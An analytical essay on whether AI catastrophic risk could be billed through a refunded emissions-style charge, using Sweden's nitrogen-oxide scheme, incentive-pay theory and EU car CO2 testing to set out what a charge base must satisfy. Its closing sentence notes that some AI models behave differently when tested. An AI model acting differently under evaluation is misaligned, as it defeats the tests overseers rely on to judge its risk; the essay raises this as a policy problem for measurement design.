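# Measuring AI risk for a refunded charge: what pollutants offer that AI safety metrics do not

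## How a refunded charge works and what it must be able to measure

Under a refunded charge, firms pay for each unit of some measured harm, and the collecting agency returns the money to them in proportion to their output. A firm that does little harm for its output gets back more than it paid, and a firm that does a lot gets back less. The state keeps almost nothing, so money moves from dirtier firms to cleaner ones. The clearest example is Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides from large boilers, introduced in 1992. *Output-Based Refunding of Emission Payments* (Sterner and Höglund, 2000) compares such a scheme with an ordinary tax.

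*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reviews recent proposals to tax AI. It lists catastrophic risk among the costs that AI companies leave out of their decisions about what to build and release. Examples include losing control of AI systems or someone using them to make biological weapons. A charge on that kind of risk would require a measure of it for each firm, each year. Researchers publish many numbers that bear on how dangerous AI models are, from test scores to accident counts. But a number can be good enough for a research paper and still be useless for billing, mostly because of how the charge is calculated.

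### The arithmetic of the refund

Write t for the rate, e_i for the emissions of firm i over a year and q_i for its output over the same year. E and Q are the totals for all the firms in the scheme. Firm i pays in t × e_i. The pot holds t × E, and the firm takes out a share of it equal to its share of output, q_i/Q. What it pays on balance is therefore

**t(e_i − (q_i/Q)E)**

A firm pays if the result is positive and receives money if it is negative. Across all firms, emissions sum to E and output shares sum to one, so the expression sums to t(E − E) = 0.

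Suppose three plants produce the same amount of energy in a year but emit 100, 200 and 300 kilograms of a pollutant, which is charged at 50 kronor per kilogram. They pay 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 kronor, for a total of 30,000. Each plant produced a third of the energy, so each gets 10,000 back. The cleanest plant gains 5,000 kronor, the middle one breaks even and the dirtiest loses 5,000.

The same formula can be written as t × q_i × (e_i/q_i − E/Q), which shows more directly what a firm is paying for. Here e_i/q_i is the firm's emissions per unit of output and E/Q is the same figure for the whole group, so the firm pays on the difference between its own emission rate and the group's. *Innovation effects of the Swedish NOx charge* (Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, 2010) describes the result as a competition among plants for the lowest emissions per unit of energy.

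Refunding the charge slightly weakens the incentive to cut emissions. If the dirtiest plant cuts one kilogram, it saves 50 kronor, but the refund pot also shrinks by 50 kronor and the plant loses its third of that, so it keeps about 33. In general, a firm keeps t(1 − q_i/Q) for each unit it cuts, where t is the charge per unit and q_i/Q is the firm's share of output. An ordinary tax would leave it the full t. With hundreds of plants, the difference hardly matters. According to Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, the largest share of output that any single owner held in the Swedish scheme was 12%, which would still leave that owner 44 kronor out of 50. The incentive would be weaker in an industry with four or five big firms, and frontier AI is closer to that. Collusion would be worse still, because the three plants in the example would make the same net payments whether they agreed to cut 100 kilograms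 each or agreed to cut nothing.

Governments accept these drawbacks because a refund makes a high rate bearable. The Swedish meters were too expensive for small boilers, and an unrefunded tax on large boilers alone would have pushed production towards the small ones. With the refund, the charge put the large plants as a group at little disadvantage to unregulated competitors and gave them less reason to protest.

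Each extra unit of output earns a firm a refund of roughly t × E/Q. This subsidizes production, so the industry shrinks less than it would under a tax. Sterner and Höglund judged this effect unimportant for nitrogen oxides, where the charge was small compared with the cost of producing energy, but thought it might matter a great deal for greenhouse gases. Under a refunded charge on AI, a developer whose hazard per unit of output equals the group average would pay nothing on balance, however fast it grew. If the concern is the growth of AI development as a whole, a tax or a cap is probably better.

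Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner show that a refunded charge gives a firm that finds a cleaner method less reason to share it than a tax would. Once its rivals adopt the method, total emissions fall, and the inventor's refund falls with them. They expect this effect to be strongest for small practical improvements that no patent protects. If many of the methods that make AI models safer are of this kind, a refunded charge would give developers a new reason to keep them secret.

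### What the formula needs from a meter

The kilogram works easily in this arithmetic because it meets four conditions. Any charge base, the quantity on which an agency levies the charge, has to meet them, and each one comes from part of the formula.

The total E is a sum across firms and months, so the base must be **additive**. One kilogram of nitrogen oxides from each of two chimneys makes two kilograms. Temperatures don't add this way, since two rooms at 20 degrees don't make anything 40 degrees. A danger rating for an AI model looks more like a temperature than a weight, at least until somebody shows what the sum of two ratings means.

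The rate t is a price per unit, so the base must be a single number with meaningful differences and ratios. Suppose an assessor finds that one AI model gives more help with cyberattacks and another deceives its users more. These two findings don't provide a single quantity to multiply by t. The assessor can weight and add them, but then the choice of weights determines who pays whom.

The agency bills for a whole year, and e_i is everything the firm emitted in that year, so the base must be **continuously metered**, with readings throughout operation. A firm inspected once a year would only need to be clean on that day. How strict the metering has to be depends on the harm. Sterner and Höglund point out that the sulphur in a plant's smoke comes entirely from its fuel, so a tax on the fuel's sulphur content is enough. Nitrogen oxides also depend on flame temperature and air supply, so a boiler's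 emissions have to be measured while it runs. It will matter later whether the hazards of AI are more like sulphur, which can be calculated from a record of inputs, or more like nitrogen oxides, which must be measured during operation.

Last, the base must be **hard to fake**, meaning that a firm must not be able to lower the reading cheaply without lowering the quantity. This matters because the formula pays the same for a low reading whether the emissions went down or only the reading did. In a refunded scheme, the other firms bear the loss from cheating, whereas under a tax the treasury would. If the dirtiest plant in the example tampers with its instrument and reports 100 kilograms instead of 300, it receives about 1,700 kronor instead of owing 5,000. The middle plant, which used to break even, now owes about 3,300, and the clean plant's gain drops from 5,000 to about 1,700.

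The charge also needs a fifth condition, **validity**, which means that the reading has to track the harm the charge is supposed to reduce. The other four conditions can hold without it, but they matter only if it holds. Electricity use, for example, meets all four, since it comes as a single number, it adds up, the utility company meters it all year and a data centre would struggle to hide it. It is close to ideal as a base for charging data centres for the strain they put on a local grid. It would be a poor base for a charge on catastrophic risk, because a developer could buy more efficient chips, halve its consumption and release exactly the same model.

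Faivre and Cen set similar requirements for any corrective tax. The tax base should approximate the harmful activity or its closest measurable proxy, an authority must be able to check it against records, and the firm must be able to reduce it. They also warn that proxies misprice harms that vary with context. They say the main arguments against taxing AI include the difficulty of defining it, measuring it and linking it to particular harms.

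### Why a ranking cannot carry a price

A refunded charge needs a single number for each developer's risk, a requirement that is easy to underestimate because such numbers are easy to produce. Suppose three AI developers, A, B and C, have equal output. A panel of experts judges A's models the least hazardous and C's the most, and scores the developers 1, 2 and 3. The charge is $6 million per point. B's score equals the average, so B breaks even.

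Now another panel looks at the same evidence and agrees entirely about the order, but thinks that hazard climbs steeply and writes 1, 4 and 9. A third panel, which sees B and C as nearly alike, writes 1, 3 and 3.5. The net payments, in millions of dollars, come out like this:

| Scores for A, B and C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | receives 6 | breaks even | pays 6 |
| 1, 4, 9 | receives 22 | receives 4 | pays 26 |
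| 1, 3, 3.5 | receives 9 | pays 3 | pays 6 |

B breaks even, collects $4 million or owes $3 million, even though the ranking stays the same. The regulator could not fix this by changing the rate, t, because it multiplies every payment by the same factor and cannot change whether B receives or owes money.

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. As *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains, he sorted scales by how the numbers can be changed and still represent the same facts. On an **ordinal scale**, such as a ranking, any change that keeps the order is legitimate, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 4, 9 are equally good. On a **ratio scale**, such as weight or length, the only legitimate change is to multiply everything by a constant, as when converting kilograms to grams. Stevens's rule was to use only statistics that stay valid under every legitimate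 change. A refunded charge meets this rule on a ratio scale, because switching from kilograms to grams and dividing the rate by a thousand leaves every bill the same.

The interval scale lies between the two. Its differences are meaningful but its zero is arbitrary, as with degrees Celsius. The formula compares each firm with an average, but the choice of zero cancels out only when all firms have equal output. Adding a constant c to the score of each of n firms changes firm i's payment by t × c × (1 − n × q_i/Q). If three developers hold a half, a quarter and a quarter of output, and the zero moves so that every score rises by 10 points, then at $6 million per point the large developer is $30 million better off and the two small ones are each $15 million worse off. So the base needs a true zero, a reading that means no harm at all. Nitrogen oxides have one, but it's not obvious what the zero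 of "hazard" would be.

Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that users of Stevens's scheme never dealt with the classical criticisms of it and that the scheme ignores decades of work in data analysis. One of their targets is software that uses scale type to guide how people analyse their data. Their complaint seems reasonable for exploring data, where treating ranks as quantities may reveal something useful and does little damage if it doesn't. It doesn't help when the scores determine an invoice. Developer B will want to know why the panel wrote 3 and not 2, and with $3 million at stake, it isn't enough to answer that the choice made no difference to the ranking.

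### Paying for the measured part of a job

Someone might find a proper quantity, with a unit and a zero, that covers only some of what makes an AI model dangerous. Economists who study pay have a well-known argument that charging for part of a problem is not always better than charging for none of it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with schoolteachers. Pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, say the supporters, and they will work harder. The opponents reply that teachers will drop whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity or clear writing, and drill the rest. (Some will do worse than drill. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who, in 1989, passed the answers to a statewide test to her own classes to improve her rating.)

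Their model makes the opponents' case precise. A worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and more effort on one can make effort on the other harder. B1 is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, B2 is the same for the unmeasured task, and k is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. If the measurement is perfectly accurate and the worker keeps doing some of both tasks, the best rate of pay for the measured task is B1 − k × B2. For example, if the unmeasured work is worth three times as much as the measured work (B1 = 1, B2 = 3) and each extra hour on the measured task displaces half an hour on the other, the best rate is 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5. Because the rate is negative, the employer would do better to discourage the measured task.

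This problem arises even when the meter has no error, so covering more of the job helps but improving the meter's accuracy does not.

Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether he is careful, and without any care the job is worthless. They prove that the owner should pay a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

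AI developers have limited safety staff and computing time, so effort on a charged hazard may well come at the expense of an uncharged one. Even boilers have a version of this problem, since plants that cut nitrogen oxides often give off more carbon monoxide and ammonia. But the argument against charging on the measured part rests on two assumptions that may not hold for AI developers. The first is that a developer will put some work into the unmeasured hazards without a charge, just as the builder on a fixed fee will do some careful work without a bonus. A developer that puts nothing into those hazards has nothing to withdraw from them, so the argument mostly doesn't apply to it. The second assumption is that k is positive. It can be negative if the work that lowers the measured hazard also makes the others easier to lower, for instance because both depend on understanding better what a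 model is doing. The best rate is then higher than the measured hazard alone would justify. Whether k is positive or negative for AI safety is an empirical question, and a regulator would want some idea of the answer before setting a rate.

Baker (1992) concludes in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* that pay based on something other than the employer's real objective will not in general produce the best effort, and that how well it does depends on how the measure relates to the objective. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by two properties, distortion and risk. This distinction is useful for a charge because noisy readings that err in both directions tend to even out over a year of billing, while distorted readings push firms the wrong way all year, and taking more of them does not correct the problem.

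Prendergast (1999), surveying this literature, notes the resulting prediction that employers will typically not tie pay to explicit measures when workers have a lot of room to shift effort between tasks. Making an AI model safe looks like that kind of work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's alternative is to use constraints where measurement fails. A regulator could charge for the hazards it can measure and set plain requirements for the rest, so that a developer could not make progress on one group by neglecting the other.

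### Output as the other half of the formula

The refund depends as much on output, q_i, as on e_i. Sterner and Höglund warn that a scheme of this kind needs a common output, which "can be hard to define". Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner say it is crucial to have a single measure of output, and output shares small enough for real competition. Sweden used useful energy, which let one scheme cover both paper mills and power stations. The pulp and paper industry, which paid in more than it got back, suggested a separate scheme for each industry.

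For AI developers, the equivalent of useful energy could be tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. Developers commonly bill customers by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose taxing AI use through tokens at the point of sale. They sketch a series of audits to verify the token counts, from outside checks to inspection of the systems themselves, and identify unsolved technical problems at every stage.

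Tokens have a further weakness as the basis for a refund. A tax on tokens gives developers a reason to produce fewer, but a refund in proportion to tokens rewards padding. In the three-plant example, if the dirtiest plant could double its recorded output, its share would rise from a third to a half and its refund from 10,000 kronor to 15,000, which would eliminate its net payment without any fall in emissions. A boiler operator has to deliver more heat or power to record more useful energy, but a developer could get more tokens by letting its model give needlessly long answers. A thousand tokens from a small, cheap model are also not obviously the same amount of output as a thousand from a large model solving a hard problem.

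Revenue avoids some of these problems, since accountants already audit it and it can be summed across different products. But it would give the largest refunds to whoever charges the highest prices, and a developer that gives its models away would have almost no recorded output. Computing power is an input, and refunding in proportion to it would reward waste. Under any of these measures, a model used only inside the company that built it might pose a hazard but have no recorded output, so the company would pay the full charge on it and get no refund. Some people may think that is right, but it would be a policy decision made implicitly through the choice of denominator.

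A refundable deposit is a related idea that does not need an output common to all firms. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) suggests that AI companies could pay a deposit and get it back with interest if their model causes no safety issues within a set period. The agency would not have to add anything up across firms or compare their sizes, but it would have to decide what counts as a safety issue and whose model caused it. This simple deposit would also treat a developer that barely avoided an incident the same as one that was never close to having one, whereas a charge per unit of harm is meant to charge them different amounts.

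## Nitrogen oxides from Swedish boilers

Nitrogen oxides from burning fuel acidify lakes, over-fertilize water and make the air less healthy to breathe. Sweden charges each plant for the emissions measured by an instrument in its flue. The plant owns and runs the instrument under rules set by the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in its *Regulations on measuring equipment for determining environmental charge on emissions* (2017), numbered NFS 2016:13. Sweden has proposed changes, which were still a draft in March 2026, according to the European Commission's *Notification of a draft text from a Member State* (2026). The draft, the Swedish EPA's *Regulations amending the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency Regulations on measuring equipment* (2025), keeps the main limits described below and mostly adds duties to document what went wrong and why.

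### From flue to invoice

A plant must sample its flue gas after any cleaning equipment, so removing nitrogen oxides from the gas lowers its bill just as much as preventing them from forming.

The gas contains nitrogen monoxide (NO) and nitrogen dioxide (NO2). A plant can measure both, or it can measure only NO and add a percentage for NO2. If a yearly test shows that NO2 makes up 2% or less of the total, the plant adds 2%. If the share is higher, it adds the share it found. If it hasn't done the test, it adds 10%. When the concentration in the gas is too low for the instrument to detect, the plant must enter the lowest concentration the instrument can detect rather than zero.

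The plant averages its readings over each half hour or hour, and valid readings must cover at least two-thirds of that time. It then multiplies the average concentration by the gas flow. If this boiler emits 10,000 cubic metres of gas in an hour, at an average of 100 milligrams per cubic metre, the gas contains a million milligrams, or one kilogram, of nitrogen oxides. The plant adds these amounts into daily, monthly and yearly totals. If the boiler runs like this for 5,000 hours in a year, the plant reports 5,000 kilograms. It must also keep the formulas and readings behind every average, so that an inspector can work backwards from the total.

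Plants may measure the flue gas flow directly or calculate it from the amount of fuel they burn, what the fuel contains, and how much oxygen or carbon dioxide is in the gas. Plants that calculate it must check the moisture in their fuel every month and the other fuel data at least once a year.

Each plant declares its emissions and useful energy by 25 January of the following year, according to the Swedish EPA's guidance for operators, *Environmental charge for emissions of nitrogen oxides*. Officials review the declarations, add them up and calculate the refund, and payment orders go out at the beginning of September. Because the procedure follows tax law, the agency or the plant can reopen a year's figures up to six years later.

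The charge for 2024 came to about 573 million kronor, according to the Swedish EPA's yearly report on the scheme, *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025). The agency kept 11 million for administration, set aside 20 million for later corrections and added about 20 million left over from the year before. The rest went back to the plants at 8.61 kronor per megawatt-hour (MWh) of useful energy. The boiler in the example owes 250,000 kronor for its 5,000 kilograms. If it delivered 35,000 MWh, it gets about 301,000 back and ends the year about 51,000 kronor ahead. Of the 415 boilers, turbines and engines in the scheme that year, 302 paid more than they got back and 113 came out ahead.

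### Checks on the instrument

At least once every calendar month, the plant tests its instrument with a gas that contains no nitrogen oxides and another with a known concentration of them. If either reading is off by more than 4% of the known concentration, the plant must adjust the instrument. Differences below 2 parts per million are exempt, since they would otherwise count as large errors at very clean plants. A failed test also invalidates every reading since the last passed test.

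If a plant tests on the first day of one month and the last day of the next, failing the second test would void about 60 days of readings. Testing weekly would limit the loss to a week, so the rule gives plants a reason to test more often than they have to.

Once a year, an independent accredited laboratory makes a **comparative measurement**, using its own equipment alongside the plant's instrument. The laboratory takes at least ten pairs of readings, normally an hour each. The systematic difference between the two instruments may be at most 10% of the plant's average reading, or 5 parts per million if that average is below 50 parts per million. The differences must also be consistent, with a standard deviation of no more than 5%. Boilers that run for less than 2,000 hours a year need this check only every third year.

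A plant would gain very little by running its boiler unusually cleanly during the laboratory's visit. The laboratory checks whether two instruments give matching readings, which they should do whether the gas is clean or dirty. The plant's bill is based on the whole year's readings, and the visit covers perhaps ten hours of them.

The yearly check is less strict than the monthly one. A plant that fails it has ten weeks to find the cause, and if it then fixes the problem without delay, the agency treats the requirement as met. The tolerances are fairly wide. For gas flow, the permitted systematic difference ranges from 3% to 15%, depending on whether the plant and the laboratory measure the flow or calculate it. A plant whose instruments read low by the full 10% allowed on concentration and 15% on flow could emit about 26% more than it reports (1.10 × 1.15 = 1.265) and still pass. The plant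 could not legally do this on purpose, because it has to correct every fault it knows about, even in equipment that meets the limits.

Errors that all plants share do less damage. If every instrument in Sweden read 10% low, every net payment would shrink by 10%, just as if the rate were 45 kronor instead of 50. Errors that differ between plants send money to the wrong firms. The agency tries to limit these differences by visiting plants every year to check that they measure and calculate in the same way. It also organizes test comparisons between the laboratories, and the body that accredits the laboratories uses the results.

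The Swedish EPA found 19 of 288 plants in breach of the rules for 2024, mostly over the monthly tests. The agency's *Impact assessment of amendments to Regulations NFS 2016:13 on measuring equipment* (2025) reports that several had also missed a check, required every three years, of whether the instrument reads correctly across its whole range. The check costs about 7,500 kronor, and instruments rarely fail it. The agency suggested making it yearly so that plants would remember it more easily, but the later draft keeps the three-year interval.

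These breaches look more like carelessness than fraud, but they are weak evidence that fraud is rare. A plant that tampers with its instrument between checks will presumably make sure it passes the monthly tests, which its own staff carry out. Cheating is more likely to be limited because a plant would have to hide it from a laboratory that visits every year and from possible audits, and the agency could reopen the bill for six years.

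### The default value

Instruments break down, and someone has to decide what a plant owes for the hours without a valid reading. The Swedish answer gets more expensive as the gap gets longer:

| Hours without a valid reading | What the plant pays for |
|---|---|
| Up to 37 hours in a month | An estimate from readings under similar operating conditions |
| Up to 1,440 more hours in a year | 1.5 times the amount measured under similar operating conditions |
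| Anything beyond that, or no approved instrument | 250 milligrams for every megajoule of fuel |

The 37 hours are about 5% of a month, which is enough for repairs and maintenance. The 1,440 hours are 60 days, so a single failed monthly test after the longest possible interval can use up nearly the whole year's allowance. For a boiler that runs day and night and emits a kilogram an hour, 1,440 hours at one and a half times the normal amount add 720 kilograms, or 36,000 kronor, to the bill.

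The last row is the **default value**, the amount a plant pays for when it has no valid measurement. A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is 3.6 million megajoules, so 250 milligrams per megajoule is 900 kilograms per GWh of fuel. Without valid measurements, a plant that burns 25 GWh of fuel in a year would pay for 22,500 kilograms, or 1.125 million kronor at 50 kronor per kilogram. At 205 kilograms per GWh, the average for the whole scheme in 2007, it would pay about 256,000 kronor. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner estimate that monitoring, including yearly calibration, costs 140,000 to 193,000 kronor per plant per year. A plant of this size with average emissions therefore saves about 869,000 kronor in charges by spending less than 200,000 on monitoring. The refund doesn't change this, because it depends on energy and not on how the plant's emissions were determined.

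The comparison is rough. The default counts energy in the fuel, while the average of 205 counts useful energy, which is usually lower. A boiler that turns 90% of its fuel into useful energy needs nearly 28 GWh of fuel to deliver 25, which raises the default bill to 1.25 million. The monitoring costs date from the 1990s, when the rate was 40 kronor. The rate of 50 did not apply in 2007 either, according to the agency, which dates the increase to 2008. (Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner date it to 2006, but the agency's totals for 2007 work out at 40 kronor per kilogram.) Small plants also emit more than average per GWh. At the 330 kilograms per GWh they emitted in 2007, the charge on 25 GWh would be about 412,000 kronor, and the instrument would still save several times its cost.

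The default would persuade the owners of even quite small boilers to buy a measuring instrument. A plant that emits 330 kilograms per GWh saves about 28,500 kronor for each GWh on which it avoids the default, so an instrument that costs 193,000 kronor a year would be worth having at about 7 GWh. But a boiler of that size emits only about 2,300 kilograms a year. At 50 kronor per kilogram, the whole charge would be about 115,000 kronor, which is less than the cost of measuring the emissions. A high default can make firms measure even when the measuring isn't worth the cost, so Sweden was probably right to leave the smallest boilers out.

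These substitute figures accounted for only about 79 of the 11,453 tonnes of emissions that plants declared in 2024, or 0.7%. One unit paid the charge on the default figure all year, so it had the highest recorded emissions per unit of energy in the scheme, regardless of what it actually emitted.

The substitute values occasionally distort the total. In 2018 the agency rejected several companies' measurements, and recorded emissions rose from 12,066 to 12,894 tonnes. They fell to 12,027 tonnes the next year, although the amount of energy was almost the same throughout. Most of the extra 850 tonnes or so was probably never emitted, but the companies still paid the charge on it. The other plants shared that money, as the refund rose from 8.41 to 8.86 kronor per MWh and then fell back to 8.41. Firms that follow the rules in a refunded scheme therefore have a financial interest in seeing them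 enforced.

### Results and costs

The scheme began in 1992 with about 200 plants. Their average emissions per unit of useful energy fell by 40% in the first three years. By 2007, when the scheme had grown to about 400 plants, the average had fallen from 407 kilograms per GWh to 205.

The average has fallen more slowly since then. In 2024 it was 176, about 57% below the starting point, and it has been slightly higher in the last four years than just before. The Swedish EPA describes this as stagnation.

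The charge may not explain all of the fall. Since 2000, plants have burned less coal, oil and peat, and more waste. A plant can also lower its emissions per unit of useful energy by recovering more heat from the same fuel, for example with a condenser that cools the flue gas. This saves fuel but doesn't make it burn more cleanly. Sweden had also set individual emission limits for plants in 1988, before the charge. Those limits probably explain little of the later fall, because most plants cut their emissions well below what the limits required.

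Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner report the costs from a survey of 114 plants between 1992 and 1996. Each kilogram of nitrogen oxides that the scheme prevented cost 25 to 40 kronor in total:

| Part of the cost | Share |
|---|---|
| Cutting the emissions | 50% |
| Increases in other pollutants | 23% |
| Monitoring and calibration | 20% |
| Distortion of production by the refund | 3% |
| Administration at the plants | 2% |
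| Administration by the agency | 1% |

Plants therefore spent about 40 öre on measuring emissions for every krona they spent on reducing them. The agency's own costs were almost nothing by comparison. The agency later gave a lower estimate for monitoring, of 100,000 kronor a year for each plant. Falling monitoring costs were one reason Sweden could bring smaller plants into the scheme.

It is harder to say whether the benefits were worth 25 to 40 kronor per kilogram. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner conclude that the benefits at least equalled the costs, but they assume that preventing a kilogram of nitrogen oxides is worth at least 40 kronor because that was the charge. If the government set the charge too high, that assumption is wrong and the conclusion may be too.

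### How well the boilers met the conditions

The Swedish regulator had a good but imperfect quantity on which to base its charge.

Nitrogen oxides are measured as a single number of kilograms partly by convention. NO and NO2 are different gases, and the rules combine them by expressing both as NO2, so a kilogram of NO counts as about one and a half kilograms of NO2. This ratio follows from the gases' molecular masses, so no panel of experts has to choose it. Plants can dispute how much NO2 is in their gas, but the difference is a few per cent and a laboratory can settle it.

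Kilograms are also **additive** as amounts of gas, but the harm they do depends on where they go. A kilogram that drifts over a city does more damage to people's lungs than one that drifts out to sea, and some lakes are more sensitive to acid than others. Sweden charges 50 kronor per kilogram wherever the gas goes, so the total measures emissions well but damage only roughly. When Sweden introduced the charge, it kept the individual limits in plants' permits, which can take account of local conditions. This is close to the mix of prices and constraints that Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest.

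Most plants in the scheme meter their emissions continuously, and only a few rely on substitute figures. The emissions figures are also fairly hard to fake, although the measurement tolerances could hide a modest error.

**Validity** is weaker. Other pollutants tend to rise when plants cut nitrogen oxides, and the charge does not cover them. The 23% in the table above is an estimate of the monetary cost of that increase. It is uncertain because nobody knows precisely how much damage these pollutants do, but it suggests that the charge shifted part of the problem to gases it does not cover. The benefit was still much larger than this loss if a kilogram of nitrogen oxides does roughly 40 kronor of harm.

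The biggest gap is in coverage. At first the charge applied only to units that produced at least 50 GWh a year. Sweden lowered the threshold to 40 GWh in 1996 and to 25 GWh in 1997. (Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner's paper prints these figures in MWh, a thousand times too small.) Sweden also exempted cement and lime works, refineries, mines, glassworks and several other industries because it feared their costs would be too high. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner report that the plants in the scheme produced about 40% of the nitrogen oxides from Sweden's stationary combustion.

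The production threshold can give plants close to it a reason to change their output. A unit that produces less than 25 GWh pays no charge and gets no refund, according to the Swedish EPA's answers to operators. In 2024 the average boiler in the timber industry emitted 321 kilograms per GWh. At that rate, a boiler that produced exactly 25 GWh would have paid about 186,000 kronor after its refund, plus the cost of its measuring instrument, and could have avoided both by producing slightly less. A very clean boiler just below the threshold would have had a reason to produce slightly more, because its refund would have exceeded its charge.

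Pulp mills also have large recovery boilers, which burn the liquid left over from making pulp. The charge does not cover them. In 2023 they produced 86% of Swedish industry's process emissions of nitrogen oxides, which exclude emissions from ordinary combustion. Process emissions have fallen by only about 18% since 1990, while emissions from industrial combustion have halved. The Swedish EPA suggests that the missing incentive may explain the difference, but the two kinds of source also differ in how easy they are to clean up, so the comparison is only suggestive. In autumn 2024 the government announced it would bring the recovery boilers into the scheme.

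Total emissions also didn't fall much in the period when the charge looks most successful. Between 1992 and 2007, they stayed at roughly 15,000 tonnes a year while the energy produced in the scheme grew by 77%. Some of that growth came from adding smaller plants, whose existing emissions had not previously been counted in the total. So the flat total doesn't show that the charge failed. It does show that halving emissions per unit of energy, which is the kind of reduction a refunded charge aims for, doesn't necessarily halve total emissions. In 2024, plants produced about the same amount of energy as in 2007 and emitted 16% less.

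### Metering or the high rate

Sweden introduced strict metering and a high price together, which makes it difficult to say how much each contributed.

The best evidence for metering comes from the survey of 114 plants, in which about a third of the reductions between 1992 and 1996 cost little or nothing. These reductions came from trimming, or adjusting combustion while the boiler runs, which plants already did constantly to get the most out of their fuel. Once they had a continuous reading of nitrogen oxides, they could adjust for those too, and many didn't consider this an extra cost. They seem to have used up these cheap improvements before turning to expensive equipment.

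We can't credit that whole third to the instruments, because the charge of 40 kronor per kilogram gave plants a reason to look at the new readings. Without the charge, some engineers would still have adjusted their boilers out of professional pride, while others would have ignored readings that had no effect on the budget. We can't tell from the survey how many there were of each. The other two-thirds of the reductions cost money, and it is hard to see why a plant would have paid for them just because it could measure its emissions.

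France introduced a charge on nitrogen oxides in 1990 at about 1% of the later Swedish rate. It did not require continuous monitoring, and it used the revenue to subsidize cleaner equipment and research. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner cite an earlier study that found no measured effect on emissions and named both the low rate and the lack of monitoring as important reasons. Since France had neither a high charge nor continuous monitoring, we can't tell from its case which mattered more. A better test would be a country that required the same monitoring as Sweden but did not charge for emissions.

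The Swedish plants themselves differed a good deal, even with the same rate and the same measuring rules. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner compare actual emissions in 1996 with the level at which further cuts would have cost more than the charge:

| Industry | Cheapest level for the plant (kg per GWh) | Actual level (kg per GWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 300 | 289 |
| Pulp and paper | 250 | 336 |
| Chemicals and food | 100 | 235 |

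Energy companies cut emissions slightly more than the price alone would justify. Plants in the other industries missed cuts that would have saved them money, and the chemical and food plants emitted more than twice as much as would have been cheapest for them. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner's explanation is that energy companies sell energy and are often publicly owned, while the people running a paper mill or a food factory have more urgent concerns than the boiler. Measuring and charging for emissions evidently works better when somebody at the plant has time to respond.

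I would be cautious about splitting the credit between the price and the meter by percentage, because the price could not have worked the same way without the meter.

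## Car CO2 and oilfield methane, charged on estimates instead of readings

Carbon dioxide (CO2) and methane are physically as simple as nitrogen oxides and are measured in the same units, grams and tonnes. But European governments tax cars on a laboratory estimate of their CO2, and in 2022 the United States passed a charge on methane from oil and gas sites that relies partly on standard averages. Sweden's nitrogen oxide charge had both a good unit and a good meter, so these two cases help to separate their effects.

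### Grams per kilometre

Before a new type of car goes on sale in the European Union (EU), a laboratory runs an example through a fixed programme of speeds and measures its CO2 in grams per kilometre. The EU uses the result to decide whether the average for each manufacturer's new cars is within the manufacturer's limit. Governments also rely on it for taxes and subsidies, as Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) point out in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, a report for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization.

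One such tax is the feebate. The government adds a fee to the price of cars whose official CO2 figure is above a dividing line and pays a rebate on cars below it. If the line is the average for all new cars, the fees exactly cover the rebates, and the scheme is a refunded charge with one car as the unit of output.

A car's official CO2 figure is a rate, in grams per kilometre, so its total emissions also depend on how far it is driven. A car with an official figure of 120 grams emits 0.6 tonnes a year if it is driven 5,000 kilometres and 3.6 tonnes if it is driven 30,000. The buyer pays the same fee either way, because the figure comes from a laboratory test done before the car is sold. *Towards zero CO2 emissions* (2025), a study from the European Commission's research centre, calculates from fuel readings and annual distances that the cars newly registered in the EU in 2021 emit 20.9 million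 tonnes of CO2 a year.

A government that only wanted to charge for CO2 could tax fuel, because the amount sold is already a good measure of the CO2 emitted. By the Commission's conversion factors, a litre of petrol produces about 2.28 kilograms of CO2 and a litre of diesel about 2.63, however the driver behaves. In this respect CO2 is more like sulphur than nitrogen oxides. Governments also tax the car because they want to influence which car people choose, and at that point there is no fuel use to measure.

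### The gap between laboratory and road

ICCT has for years compared cars' official figures with the fuel logs that drivers keep on the German website Spritmonitor.de. Cars first registered in 2001 emitted 4% more CO2 on the road than their official figures under the EU's old laboratory test. For cars registered in 2016, Díaz and colleagues put the gap at about 37%. A 2017 ICCT estimate, reprinted in Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*, put it at 42%.

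A steady gap between official and on-road emissions would do little harm to a refunded charge, as would an error shared by all the Swedish boilers' instruments. But the gap under the old test grew about ninefold, so manufacturers got credit for cuts that mostly didn't happen on the road. ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2024) compares combustion and hybrid cars built in 2009 and 2022. Their official figures, on the scale of the old test, fell from 146 grams per kilometre to 118, while their emissions on the road fell only from 172 to 162.

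Manufacturers could achieve this legally. They knew the test's sequence of speeds in advance, and anything that saved fuel in the test lowered the official figure, whether or not it saved fuel on the road. Changes in how people drive, and in the equipment they use while driving, may also explain some of the growth. A Swedish boiler operator cannot lower the bill by tailoring a boiler to a test, because the bill covers the whole year's emissions. AI developers may be able to tailor their models to tests, since some models behave differently when tested.

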